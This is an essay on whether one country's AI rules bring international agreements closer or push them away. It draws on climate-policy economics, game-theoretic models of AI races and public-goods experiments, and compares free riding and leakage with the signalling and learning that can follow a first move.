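# Whether unilateral national AI rules pave the way for international agreements

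## What counts as acting first on AI, and what would count as helping?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through national law, although AI companies sell across borders and their systems can cause harm across borders too. A unilateral rule is a binding rule or restraint that one country, or the European Union (EU) acting as one jurisdiction, adopts without waiting for others. The first mover is the country that adopts such a rule before its main rivals, and a follower is a country that later adopts a similar rule or joins an agreement. International agreements are commitments between governments, including binding treaties and non-binding declarations, standards and dialogues. Policymakers and scholars disagree about whether a first mover brings an agreement closer or gives other governments a reason to hold back.

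The disagreement is sharpest over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2026, President Donald Trump told CBS that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave America in "a deep second position" to China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a blunter remark that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

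Others reply that somebody has to start. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) accepts that holding back might be a sensible way to obtain an agreement, but thinks it more likely that domestic regulation spurs international action. He also admits that this claim needs much more justification than the essay gives it. Before talks on AI between the United States and China, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, similarly said that if Washington wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they bind American companies equally. That is a bargaining position, and it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do once Washington had complied.

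Very few people want one country to stop developing AI alone, as Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out. It notes that Pause AI, the largest activist group in the area, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. The practical dispute is over whether lesser national rules should come before an international agreement or wait for one.

### Why one country's caution benefits others

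AI systems built in one country are often used in others, so they may cause harm far from where they were trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment, lists this as one reason governments struggle to manage AI separately. Safety is therefore partly a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. If American rules prevent a runaway cyberattack, people in Brazil and China are also safer, even though they contributed nothing.

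Suppose a rule costs the country that adopts it C, spares that country harm worth H, and spares the rest of the world harm worth W. If H exceeds C, the country gains by acting alone and needs no agreement. If C is larger than H but smaller than H + W, the world gains from the rule but the country that adopts it loses. Each government would then prefer to free ride, benefiting from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. An international agreement is a way to stop this, because each government accepts its own cost in return for the others' restraint.

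The same problem arises between companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a free-rider problem among frontier developers, in which self-interested firms take too little care because a careless firm could devastate the whole industry but would bear only part of the damage. Governments probably have somewhat more reason to take care than firms do, since they answer for their citizens as well as their companies' profits, and so more of the harm falls on people they care about.

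Sunstein's case for acting alone rests on that share. Nobody would have delayed the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, until China passed a similar law, because dirty air harms Americans whatever China does. In Sunstein's view, much AI regulation is similar. Rules that prevent fraud or protect property and cybersecurity do enough good at home to justify adopting them alone, so H exceeds C in the terms above. In a comment on the essay, a reader, Matt Reardon, objected that the live debate is about rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that those rules affect the capabilities over which countries compete. The objection seems right for limits on frontier development, where C may be very large, and it weakens Sunstein's argument there. The argument still holds for a large body of ordinary regulation.

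Leakage is the movement of a regulated activity to countries without the rule. A free rider carries on as before and benefits from the extra safety, whereas leakage reduces that safety because the dangerous work continues elsewhere. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents the strong version of the argument, in which national safety rules put a country's developers at a disadvantage, development migrates to less cautious jurisdictions, and the risk moves without falling. It supports this with a formal model of competition. The model shows that leakage could cancel a rule's benefit, but not how much frontier development would move, which also depends on laboratories' need for chips, power and staff.

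### Three kinds of first move

Governments can act first in quite different ways, and arguments about "regulating first" often slide between them.

One way for a country to act first is to restrain its own developers. The US government did so in 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and kept them off the market for weeks. The Center for American Progress points out that the same government exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from its framework for frontier systems.

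Another way to act first is to set rules for market access, which bind foreign and domestic sellers alike. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and imposes strict standards on high-risk uses, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. Foreign providers must meet those standards to sell in the EU.

Governments also take measures aimed at other countries. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls meant to slow China's progress in AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls them sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial (applying to foreign companies or to conduct abroad). The United States was still adding to these measures in November 2026, when it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle'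 AI industry* (2026).

The three differ in who bears the cost. When a government restrains only its own developers, they bear the cost and foreign rivals may gain, so free riding and leakage are most severe in this case. A market-access rule spreads the cost over everyone who sells in that market, and a company cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. Chip controls put much of the burden on the target, which has no rule to imitate and a strong motive to retaliate or find other suppliers. The legal instrument is a poor guide to who bears the cost, because Washington has used export-control law to hold back both China and Anthropic.

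A company's promise does not count as a national first move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), commits the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and asks governments to require the same of its competitors. This would become a unilateral rule in the sense used here only if a government imposed that requirement. US state laws, such as the audit requirement Illinois has passed for frontier models, are an intermediate case because they bind companies but cannot commit the country.

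Who acted first also depends on which rule is meant. China moved first on generative AI services, with interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* also describes an extensive Chinese framework for AI risks. Trump, however, told CBS that China had no restrictions of the kind under discussion. There may not yet be a first mover on limits to the pace of frontier development.

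### Four outcomes that people call success

Suppose a country has acted and something has happened abroad. At least four different things might deserve the name of success.

Other countries may copy the rule into their own law. Car standards in the United States are the textbook example. Manufacturers wanted to sell in California's large and wealthy market, and national standards came to follow the state's stricter ones. Political scientists call this the California effect. The Brussels effect is a similar process between countries, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies or governments find it easier to adopt them than to diverge. Copying can achieve a great deal, but a country that has only copied a rule has made no commitment to other countries and remains free to repeal it.

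Governments may instead adopt a non-binding text or set up a dialogue. The US-Chinese dialogue that Bessent outlined in November 2026 covers sharing testing practices and communicating about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later in Shenzhen, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were still setting out contrasting approaches to AI governance, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

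Other countries may sign a binding treaty, and they may or may not obey it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI regulations, particularly those that China proposes, would do little to reduce the rivalry between the United States and China. They say the regulations would probably disadvantage the United States more because, in their view, China has a history of ignoring or avoiding such burdens. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further, arguing that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty limiting AI capabilities. If that were true, a first mover might get every country it wanted to sign and still be the only one limiting its AI.

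These outcomes need not occur in order. The United States got emissions trading included in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, despite European opposition, but never ratified the treaty. So a country can shape a binding agreement without restraining itself first or joining the agreement afterwards. It also matters which countries join. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects competition between governments to encourage harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests, and the high stakes to push countries towards isolationism. An AI agreement among allies would be a real agreement, but it would not bind the rival whose behaviour prompted the worry.

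Acting first helps if it makes one of these outcomes come sooner, or in a stronger form, than it otherwise would have. Helping in this sense is narrower than doing good, because a national rule may be worth having even when no other country follows it, and an agreement may be a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can require long negotiations.

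### Pioneers and leaders

Some first movers are not trying to get other states to follow them. In *Environmental leaders and pioneers*, Liefferink and Wurzel (2016) distinguish a state's environmental ambitions at home from its ambitions abroad. A pioneer adopts strict rules for domestic reasons and pays little attention to whether others follow, while a leader actively seeks followers. They call a leader that demands action abroad but does little at home a symbolic leader, and they put the United States at Kyoto in that class.

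Some leaders that are ambitious in both respects set an example and keep to it whatever other states do. Others, which Liefferink and Wurzel call conditional pushers, put their own measures into effect only if other states adopt similar ones, because they care most that competing companies from different countries face the same rules. A law can do this with a conditional commitment, a rule that takes effect, tightens or lapses depending on what other countries do.

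Outsiders can't easily tell a conditional pusher from a government that does not want to act and has found a good excuse. For example, the Center for American Progress says Bessent's remark about pausing could mean that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, or that nothing would.

The motives behind the AI Act are mixed. Some of its proponents stress civil rights, which would make the EU a pioneer. Others, according to the Stimson Center's *AI Regulation*, argue that its purpose was to inspire a Brussels effect and give Europe an advantage in the contest over AI governance, which is the aim of a leader. The same analysis suggests that China's broad approach probably stems partly from a desire for more government control over the AI sector, a domestic aim.

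However, Liefferink, Andersen and colleagues, in *Leaders, Pioneers and Followers in Environmental Governance*, adopt a definition of followership that requires intent only from the follower, who must act with reference to what the earlier country did. A pioneer can therefore acquire followers by accident. Liefferink and colleagues also warn that governments may arrive at similar policies independently and that intent is difficult to observe. This warning matters more for AI than the typology does.

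### Would it have happened anyway?

Given that warning, the order of events proves little. Several plans for AI begin with action at home. Amodei's starts with one company's commitment, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally to worldwide coordination, though the steps need not come in that order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists domestic regulation before an international agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project among allies. These plans propose a sequence, which could be sensible even if the first step did nothing to cause the second.

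To judge whether a first mover helped, we can ask whether the agreement would have come as soon, or in the same form, without it. We can't observe what would have happened, but four questions can help us judge.

- What exactly did the first mover do, and whom did its rule bind?
- How long did the agreement take to arrive?
- Through which mechanism did it come? There may have been a demonstration effect, in which others change course because the first mover has shown that a rule is affordable, workable or sincerely meant. Regulated companies may have lobbied to have their foreign rivals bound too, or the first mover may have used its market as leverage.
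- What else could explain the agreement, such as a disaster, a new technology or pressure from a third country?

Europe's move to cleaner cars shows how the test works. In the 1980s Germany pushed for EU legislation that brought in catalytic converters and unleaded petrol, which France, Italy and Britain fiercely opposed at first. Liefferink and Wurzel attribute Germany's success mainly to its economic weight, since it had the EU's largest car industry and car market, but also to its diplomacy and technical expertise. They argue that Denmark, with the same ambitions but less weight, would have failed or taken much longer.

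That judgment is plausible but unproven. The fourth question also has a rival answer. The United States had been setting the norm for car emissions standards in the 1970s, so Germany may have been passing on a change that began elsewhere. The EU could also turn German pressure into binding law through its legislative process, which has no worldwide equivalent. The case is good evidence that a large market gives a government leverage, but much weaker evidence that going first produces treaties.

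Choosing cases is also difficult because people remember unilateral rules that ended in a treaty and forget most of those that nobody followed. In a hypothetical example, forty countries each adopt a rule alone, and agreements follow in ten cases. Historians write about all ten successes but only two of the thirty failures. Their readers see a success rate of 83 percent (ten of twelve), when the true rate is 25 percent (ten of forty).

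Even the true rate would not measure the effect of going first. Measuring that requires a comparison with similar problems on which no country moved early. If agreements came just as often in those cases, the first movers added nothing. The comparison is hard to make fairly, because countries that move first differ from the rest. Liefferink and colleagues cite the political scientist Martin Jänicke's observation that the most important characteristic of green pioneers is a high degree of economic development. Rich countries can more easily afford strict rules and have more to offer or threaten in negotiations, so wealth could produce both the early rule and the later treaty.

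The bias does not always make first movers look more successful. If one country's restraint let its rivals relax, and talks that might have succeeded never began, there is no treaty to study and the damage is as invisible as the forgotten failures. Famous cases such as the 1997 treaty against foreign bribery can still show how a first move influenced other governments, especially where records show who changed position and why, but not how often the same move would work.

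## Why might acting first make an agreement harder?

The standard argument that going first can backfire comes from the economics of pollution. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts its emissions of a global pollutant by more than its own interest requires. In his model, other countries respond by cutting less, which cancels part of the gain. If the countries negotiate afterwards, the result may be worse than if nobody had gone first.

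### How one country's effort lowers another's

In Hoel's model, each country chooses how much pollution to cut. The pollutant spreads around the world, so a country benefits from every country's cuts but pays only for its own. Each additional cut brings less benefit as the world's total cuts grow, and costs a country more as its own cuts grow. A self-interested government keeps cutting until one more unit would cost its country more than the country would gain. It ignores the benefit to other countries, so every country cuts too little.

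Now suppose country A does more than this. The total rises, so the next unit is worth less to country B. B's costs have not changed, so it cuts back. B's reaction function gives its best level of effort for each level of A's effort. Brandt (2003) shows in *Unilateral actions* that the slope of this function lies between −1 and 0, so B cuts its effort by only part of a unit for each unit A adds. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. If B did more when A did more, the efforts would be strategic complements.

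A made-up example, not Hoel's, illustrates this with numbers. Two countries each receive 12Q − Q²/2 − q²/2, where q is the country's own effort and Q is the total. The first two terms are the benefit and the last is the cost. One more unit of effort adds 12 − Q to the benefit and q to the cost, so each country does best when q equals 12 − Q. Its q is then half of what is left after subtracting the other country's effort from 12.

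| | A's effort | B's effort | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| A commits to 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Equal treaty | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Unequal treaty | 6.2 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 49.9 | 63.3 |

Without coordination, countries A and B each choose 4 units. If A commits to 6, B drops to 3, so A's two extra units raise the total by only one. Compared with the uncoordinated outcome, A loses 6.5 and B gains 7.

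The offset can also be less than half. In *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, Sturm and Weimann (2004) built a five-country version of Hoel's model in which one country raises its abatement effort from 30 to 40. The other four each drop from 47 to 46, which cancels four-tenths of the extra effort, so total abatement still rises from 218 to 224.

In Hoel's model, the first mover makes an extra effort because it is assumed to have an additional preference for a clean world. Brandt points out that a government that cared only about its own payoff, and knew how others would react, would never do this. It would commit to less effort instead. In the example, A's most profitable commitment is an effort of just 2.4, which leads B to raise its effort to 4.8 and leaves the total at 7.2. A then gets 57.6, exactly what it would get under the equal treaty, so it has no reason to sign. In Sturm and Weimann's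 version, a selfish first mover likewise cuts its effort, from 30 to about 18.

### What the first move does to the negotiation

The no-agreement outcome is what each side gets if the talks fail. Before A's commitment, each country's outcome was 56, so both would have accepted an equal treaty paying 57.6. After the commitment, B gets 63 without any treaty, so it refuses the equal treaty. If the two governments will consider only equal treaties, the total stays at 9 when it could have been 9.6.

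This is a small version of Hoel's second result. According to Sturm and Weimann's summary, a country that makes extra cuts beforehand weakens its bargaining position, and the countries then agree on smaller total cuts than they otherwise would have. Brandt summarises the result more cautiously, saying that total emissions rise only in the worst case. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government into cutting emissions alone.

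In this example, A's first move rules out the equal treaty, but the two countries could still agree to an unequal one that is much worse for A. If A does 6.2 and B does 3.4, the total is again 9.6 and each country gets slightly more than it would without an agreement.

A could also make the equal treaty possible again by threatening to go back to 4 if the talks fail, as long as B believed the threat. So Hoel's result holds only if the country cannot reverse its first move. A conditional commitment, which lapses if others do not join, would avoid the problem.

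### Leakage through trade and relocation

Much of the early theory left out trade, so in those models countries affected one another only through pollution. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) adds trade and splits a country's response to other countries' emissions cuts into three effects.

- **Free riding.** The air is cleaner, so the country can afford to pollute more. This is Hoel's effect.
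- **Substitution.** Foreign cuts make polluting goods more expensive worldwide, so countries without limits produce more of them. This is carbon leakage, and Copeland and Taylor cite a common estimate that it offsets 25 percent of the original cut. Consumers respond in the other direction, because a clean environment is now cheap compared with polluting goods, but leakage is the stronger force wherever a country makes such goods.
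- **Income.** A country that exports polluting goods becomes richer when their price rises. Richer people want a cleaner environment, and their government tightens its rules.

Copeland and Taylor find that without trade, countries' efforts to cut emissions are always substitutes, meaning that when one does more, others do less, as long as people want a cleaner environment when they get richer. With trade, a strong enough income effect can make these efforts complements, so that poor countries cut their emissions because rich ones did. But if poor exporters of polluting goods cut first, rich importers would lose income and might pollute more. Copeland and Taylor admit that the strength of these responses is unclear, so they show only that leakage does not settle whether one country's cuts lead others to pollute more.

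Limits on frontier AI could also cause free riding and leakage. Leakage could happen because unrestricted developers win customers or because companies move abroad, though Copeland and Taylor leave out the second channel. The income effect is probably weaker than it is for pollution. A government might care more about safety if its country grew rich from AI exports, but it would also face a larger industry lobbying against limits.

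### What the result depends on

Hoel assumes that every country except the first mover is selfish, and he explicitly sets aside whether one country's action might lead others to behave similarly. Sturm and Weimann tested whether it does with 120 economics students in groups of five. The students played ten rounds as countries deciding how much to cut. In half the groups, one player moved first and the others saw that choice. Most of these leaders began close to the level that was best for the group, but few of the other players cooperated, and most exploited the leaders.

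This gives Hoel some support, but the players were anonymous students who had just had a lesson on the selfish strategy, whereas governments have reputations to protect and deal with each other for decades.

Hoel also assumes that everyone knows the costs. If they don't, a country that goes first may reveal that action is cheap. Brandt shows that other countries can then find it worthwhile to do more.

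Technology is fixed in the model too, but in reality a first mover may develop cheaper methods that others can copy. Bosetti and De Cian, in *A Good Opening*, weighed this benefit against leakage through energy markets, where cuts by rich countries make fossil fuels cheaper for everyone else. When rich countries aimed to halve their emissions from 2005 levels by 2050, the shared technology did not offset the incentive to burn cheaper fuel. Free riding was weaker when developing countries had credibly committed to join later, because they avoided investing in carbon-intensive technology.

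The most important assumption is that efforts are substitutes, meaning that A's effort makes B's next unit of effort less valuable. This is why B does less. If A's effort did not change that value, B would not react, and if A's effort raised it, B would do more.

### Is AI safety effort a substitute or a complement?

Some of the work done by the first country to act probably substitutes for work by others. Once one country has published a good way to test models for dangerous abilities, a second country gains little by developing its own.

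Countries' efforts to build dangerous systems carefully are instead complements on this account, meaning that each country's care achieves more when the other is careful too, because a single careless developer could cause a global disaster. Suppose the AI programmes of countries A and B each carry a separate chance of catastrophe. If B's chance is 50 percent and A cuts its own from 20 to 10 percent, the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 40 to 45 percent. If B's chance is only 10 percent, the same cut by A raises it from 72 to 81 percent, which is nearly twice the improvement.

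But countries building AI also compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for first place. Hoel's model includes the danger to others but not the contest. In a contest, one side's restraint also gives the other a better chance of winning.

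Much of this work builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster harms every team equally. A team that cuts safety to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

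Under the scoring rule, a leader can take more precautions and still win if its rival also takes some, but it can lose if it goes too far alone. For example, a leader might have capability 2 and its rival 1.5. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level just under 0.5 and still win. If the rival raises its safety to 0.3, the leader can go to almost 0.8. But if the leader goes to 0.8 while the rival stays at zero, the rival wins by 1.5 to 1.2, and the less careful team builds the system.

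Later models differ on how a rival responds, largely because they define the value of winning differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. An extra unit of capability then adds the same amount of security whatever the rival does, so a country that pauses first reduces its own security without giving the other a reason to slow down.

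Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses payoffs that make pauses substitutes, meaning that one country's pause gives its rival more reason to race. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing therefore adds 0.7 when the rival pauses but only 0.4 when the rival races. Gan stresses that these values are not based on evidence.

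In other models, restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other when the danger is large. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology that could destroy both of their businesses. Each firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but if the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. A first move could then work if the rival sees it quickly. If the rival finds out too slowly, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues, and both firms may race for ever. With fast enough information, both eventually stop, but each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

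### When slowing down invites a rival to overtake

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can change speed at any time, where the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety knowledge. Racing is the stable outcome when risk is low, and careful pacing is the stable outcome when risk is high. Both are stable in between, so a small difference may determine whether firms race or pace themselves.

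One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples starts in this middle range, with one firm slightly ahead of its rival. The leader slows down and the rival catches up. If the rival expects mutual restraint, both then stay at a safe pace permanently. If the rival races whatever happens, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. Slowing down is then worth slightly less to the leader than racing at once (0.3396 against 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow). The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, so the result depends on what each side expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

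The two sides may also differ in how much they want to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if both fear losing control of the technology enough, and both race if neither does, most readily when they are almost level. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

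The worrying case for a first mover is called subversion. The leading state pauses because it is likely to win and fears disaster, but the trailing state sees a small chance of overtaking it and races. Better communication would not help, because neither state has misunderstood the other.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, which gives restraint some chance of spreading. But participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose unsafe development. A leader that slows down may therefore get a better response from a rival that is level with it than from one that sees a chance to catch up. The participants were playing a simplified game, so the result is weak evidence of how strong either tendency would be between governments.

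Gan models how far a leader can slow down before a rival overtakes it, assuming that the rival starts six months behind and makes 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops advancing, the rival has fewer ideas to pick up as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to draw level. The leader could also cut capability research from half of its computing power to about 0.9 percent and never lose its lead, because the rival's own research is so slow. These figures are sensitive to the scenario's assumptions. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

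Within those limits, pausing alone can greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, that chance is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do. But these results depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. Without it, the chance is still 79 percent even if both countries pause for 24 months.

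A national rule can also make the world less safe. Gan tests a monthly limit on the risk that the leading country's developers may take while the rival keeps racing. The limit makes a catastrophe caused by the leader less likely but raises the total risk to the world, because it slows the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up.

These models are probably too pessimistic about first movers. Fudenberg and Koh assume that countries' actions do not affect how safety knowledge grows, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The models therefore leave out the possibility that one country's rules lead to better safety methods, which then make its rivals safer too.

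Gan's work still suggests that an early slowdown could spoil a later agreement, even without free riding. When two countries pause together, each has to be able to catch the other cheating before it is too late to respond. The faster the country behind could catch up, the more monitoring this takes, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, that point comes when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. A leader that slowed down alone, and let the catch-up time shrink from 12 months to six, would lose the time that made a mutual pause enforceable. Halving the cost of monitoring would halve the catch-up time needed.

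## How can one country's restraint persuade others?

Hoel assumed that governments know what restraint costs and care only about their own payoff. If either assumption is wrong, one country's restraint may lead others to do more. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, list nine ways other countries may react when one cuts its emissions. In three of these, free riding and two kinds of leakage, the other countries cut less. In the remaining six they cut more, either because they learn something from the first mover or feel they ought to match it.

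### Action as evidence of low cost

A government that wants others to act has a reason to say that action is cheap, so the others have a reason to doubt it. In Brandt's model, a country can convince them through its own actions. All countries face the same unknown cost, and one of them pays to learn it. That country can't prove its finding with a report, but if the cost is low, it can take more action than a country facing high costs ever would, even to deceive the others. The other countries then conclude that action is cheap for them too, and they do more.

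Suppose other countries' response would be worth 10 to country A. Each unit of early action costs a low-cost country 1 and a high-cost country 2. A high-cost country could profit from bluffing with fewer than five units, so A has to take five units of action to convince the others that its costs are low. This costs a low-cost country 5 and brings it 10.

The argument depends on countries having similar costs. If B can learn little about its own costs from A's, B responds less, and Brandt finds that below some level of similarity A no longer gains by moving first. If the costs are unrelated, A instead has an incentive to do less, so that others mistake it for a high-cost country, expect little from it, and do more themselves.

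The first country to act may not have to make its full effort before others join. In a related model by Schwerhoff and colleagues, a full effort by either of two countries gives each of them a benefit a, and costs the country making it c if its costs are high. The leader makes part of its effort early to show that its costs are low. That part must be at least a/(c − a) of the whole, or a high-cost country would gain by doing the same, drawing the other country in and then stopping. If a is 1 and c is 5, a quarter of the effort is enough, but if c is 3, the leader must do half. If c is below 2, the required part is more than the full effort, so no first step is convincing.

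Brandt also considers how such evidence affects domestic politics. Industries that oppose a rule say it would be ruinously expensive, a claim that becomes harder to maintain once a similar country has adopted the rule cheaply. One country's action reveals much less about the benefits, since its emissions cuts hardly change the climate. Similarly, a national law on AI testing could show foreign governments what testing costs developers, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

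Brandt also warns that the country that goes first is likely to be disappointed. Governments differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, and the one with the highest expectations is the most likely to move, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Suppose five governments guess that the response will be worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the true value is 6, so their guesses are right on average. If moving first costs 7, only the two most optimistic governments would consider it, and either would lose by it. A first mover can avoid this loss if it profits in some other way. Brandt's example is Denmark, whose subsidised wind-turbine makers stood to gain large export markets if other countries cut their emissions.

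Free riding can also cancel the signal's effect. In the model in *Leadership and Climate Policy* (Mideksa 2021), followers learn from the leader's effort that costs are low, but they also free ride on that effort. If they reduce their own effort by exactly as much as the leader adds, the total stays the same.

A timid first move may even discourage other countries. Mideksa argues that when rich countries committed to cutting emissions by only 5 percent under the Kyoto Protocol, they signalled that cuts were expensive or not worth much. This could help explain why fewer countries took on targets in the second round, although the absence of the United States explains it at least as well.

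### Making restraint cheaper to copy

The first country to adopt a restraint can lower its cost for others as well as reveal that cost. Hale and Urpelainen (2015), in *When and how can unilateral policies promote the international diffusion*, model a large market that adopts an ambitious rule. In their model, companies develop new technology to keep selling there, which makes a similar rule cheaper for governments that had found it too expensive. They support the model with case studies of wind turbines and solar cells. Brandt gives the substitutes for ozone-depleting CFCs as another example.

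This mechanism only requires other countries to find the technology's price attractive. According to Mideksa, Chinese manufacturers acquired the technology and skills to make solar panels partly because of European climate policy. Schwerhoff and colleagues note that India could then make solar power a central part of its national climate plan. Dolphin and Pollitt (2021), in *The International Diffusion of Climate Policy*, likewise propose that governments adopt climate policies partly because they gain access to better foreign technology.

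Governments also learn from each other how to write rules. Schwerhoff and colleagues quote the political economist Elinor Ostrom's observation that Los Angeles took decades to control its pollution, while cities such as Beijing moved quickly once they saw the benefits. They also cite evidence that officials often overestimate the cost of environmental rules beforehand, so trying a rule tends to show that it costs less than expected. But in their model of policy learning, the second country adopts a policy only if it has worked in the first, so a badly designed rule discourages others from acting on the problem. Waiting is also attractive, because the country that experiments bears the harm from its mistakes while others can use what it learns.

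It is less clear whether a large or a small country makes the best first mover. According to Schwerhoff and colleagues, a small country can inform others well, because they learn from how strict its policy is, not from how many tonnes of emissions it saves. Hale and Urpelainen's mechanism requires a large market, presumably because companies will not redesign their products for a small one. A small country might therefore be able to show that a rule works but not to lower its cost.

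Technology also has to be able to cross borders. Mehling (2025) warns that governments which fragment the international flow of goods, capital and ideas risk blocking these benefits and making decarbonisation slower and more expensive. AI safety methods would face a similar obstacle if governments or companies kept them secret, because a method for testing models can lower a rival's costs only if the rival can obtain it.

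### Fairness in the laboratory

Many people will contribute to a shared benefit at their own expense if others do too. To study whether a leader can make use of this willingness, economists run games in which one player chooses first and the others see that choice.

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), 12 groups of five people played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Players chose how much to invest in a "public bad", which, like pollution, profits the investor and harms the group. Followers invested 13 percent less when a leader set a good example. This benefited the leaders, but by less than their restraint had cost them.

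*Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) reports a companion experiment in which each token a player kept out of the polluting project cost that player 0.2 and gave each of the other four players 0.1. A leader could therefore break even only if each follower held back at least half a token for every token the leader did. In some rounds restraint cost the leader nothing, and the results suggest that followers took into account whether it was costly. *Leadership and International Climate Cooperation* (Schwerhoff, 2013) cites other research with a similar finding, that followers responded less to contributions that had been painless for the leader.

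Whether leaders choose the role also matters. In *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, Rivas and Sutter (2008) gave each member of a four-person group 25 units per round. Every unit that a player gave to the group paid 0.4 to each member, so a selfish player would give nothing. Over the first 16 rounds, players gave an average of 15.70 units when anyone could volunteer to go first and 10.04 when everyone chose at once. When Rivas and Sutter imposed the volunteers' order of play on new groups, players gave an average of only 8.74 units.

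Volunteers may get better results partly because generous people are the ones who volunteer. Leaders did better still when they had the power to exclude a player from the next round, which raised average contributions to 20.78. Gürerk also finds that rewards and punishments raise contributions more than setting an example does, and that adding an example to them doesn't raise contributions further.

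Leading by example works less well when players have unequal stakes. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) put 192 students into pairs in which one player gained more than the other from the shared benefit. In one version, theory predicts that the player with more to gain will give nothing if they choose first, leaving the other to contribute. Pairs playing in that order gave an average of 10.2 tokens between them, compared with 14.3 when both chose at once. The leaders could not exploit their position as fully as theory predicts, partly because some followers gave less than would have earned them the most, to punish leaders who gave almost nothing.

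In another version, the gap between the players was so wide that, in theory, the one with more to gain should contribute everything, even when going first. The results were close to that prediction. Followers were willing to punish a selfish leader but not to reward a generous one, and a country that fears a danger much more than its rivals do is in the generous leader's position. Players tended to delay when Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) let them choose when to contribute, apparently because they sensed that going first carries risks.

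Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021), who pool many experiments, note that a leader raises contributions in most studies, while Yu and Kocher (2020) list several with weak or insignificant effects. Differences in the payoffs probably explain some of this. In Rivas and Sutter's game, and in van der Heijden and Moxnes's, a follower's most profitable choice is the same whatever the leader does. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues and by Sturm and Weimann, a selfish follower does less when the leader does more, which is the incentive that worried Hoel. Leaders find it harder to raise contributions under those conditions, which are also closer to those governments face when they share a pollution problem.

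There are other reasons to doubt that governments would respond as the students did. Rivas and Sutter's players earned about 14 euros each, so they risked little by trusting the wrong person. They had equal resources and could see exactly what the leader had given up. Schwerhoff reports that leadership has less effect when players start with different resources, and less still when they don't know what the others have. Governments have vastly different resources and often conceal them. They also need the support of legislatures, industries and armed forces, so a minister's sense of fairness may not shape the final decision.

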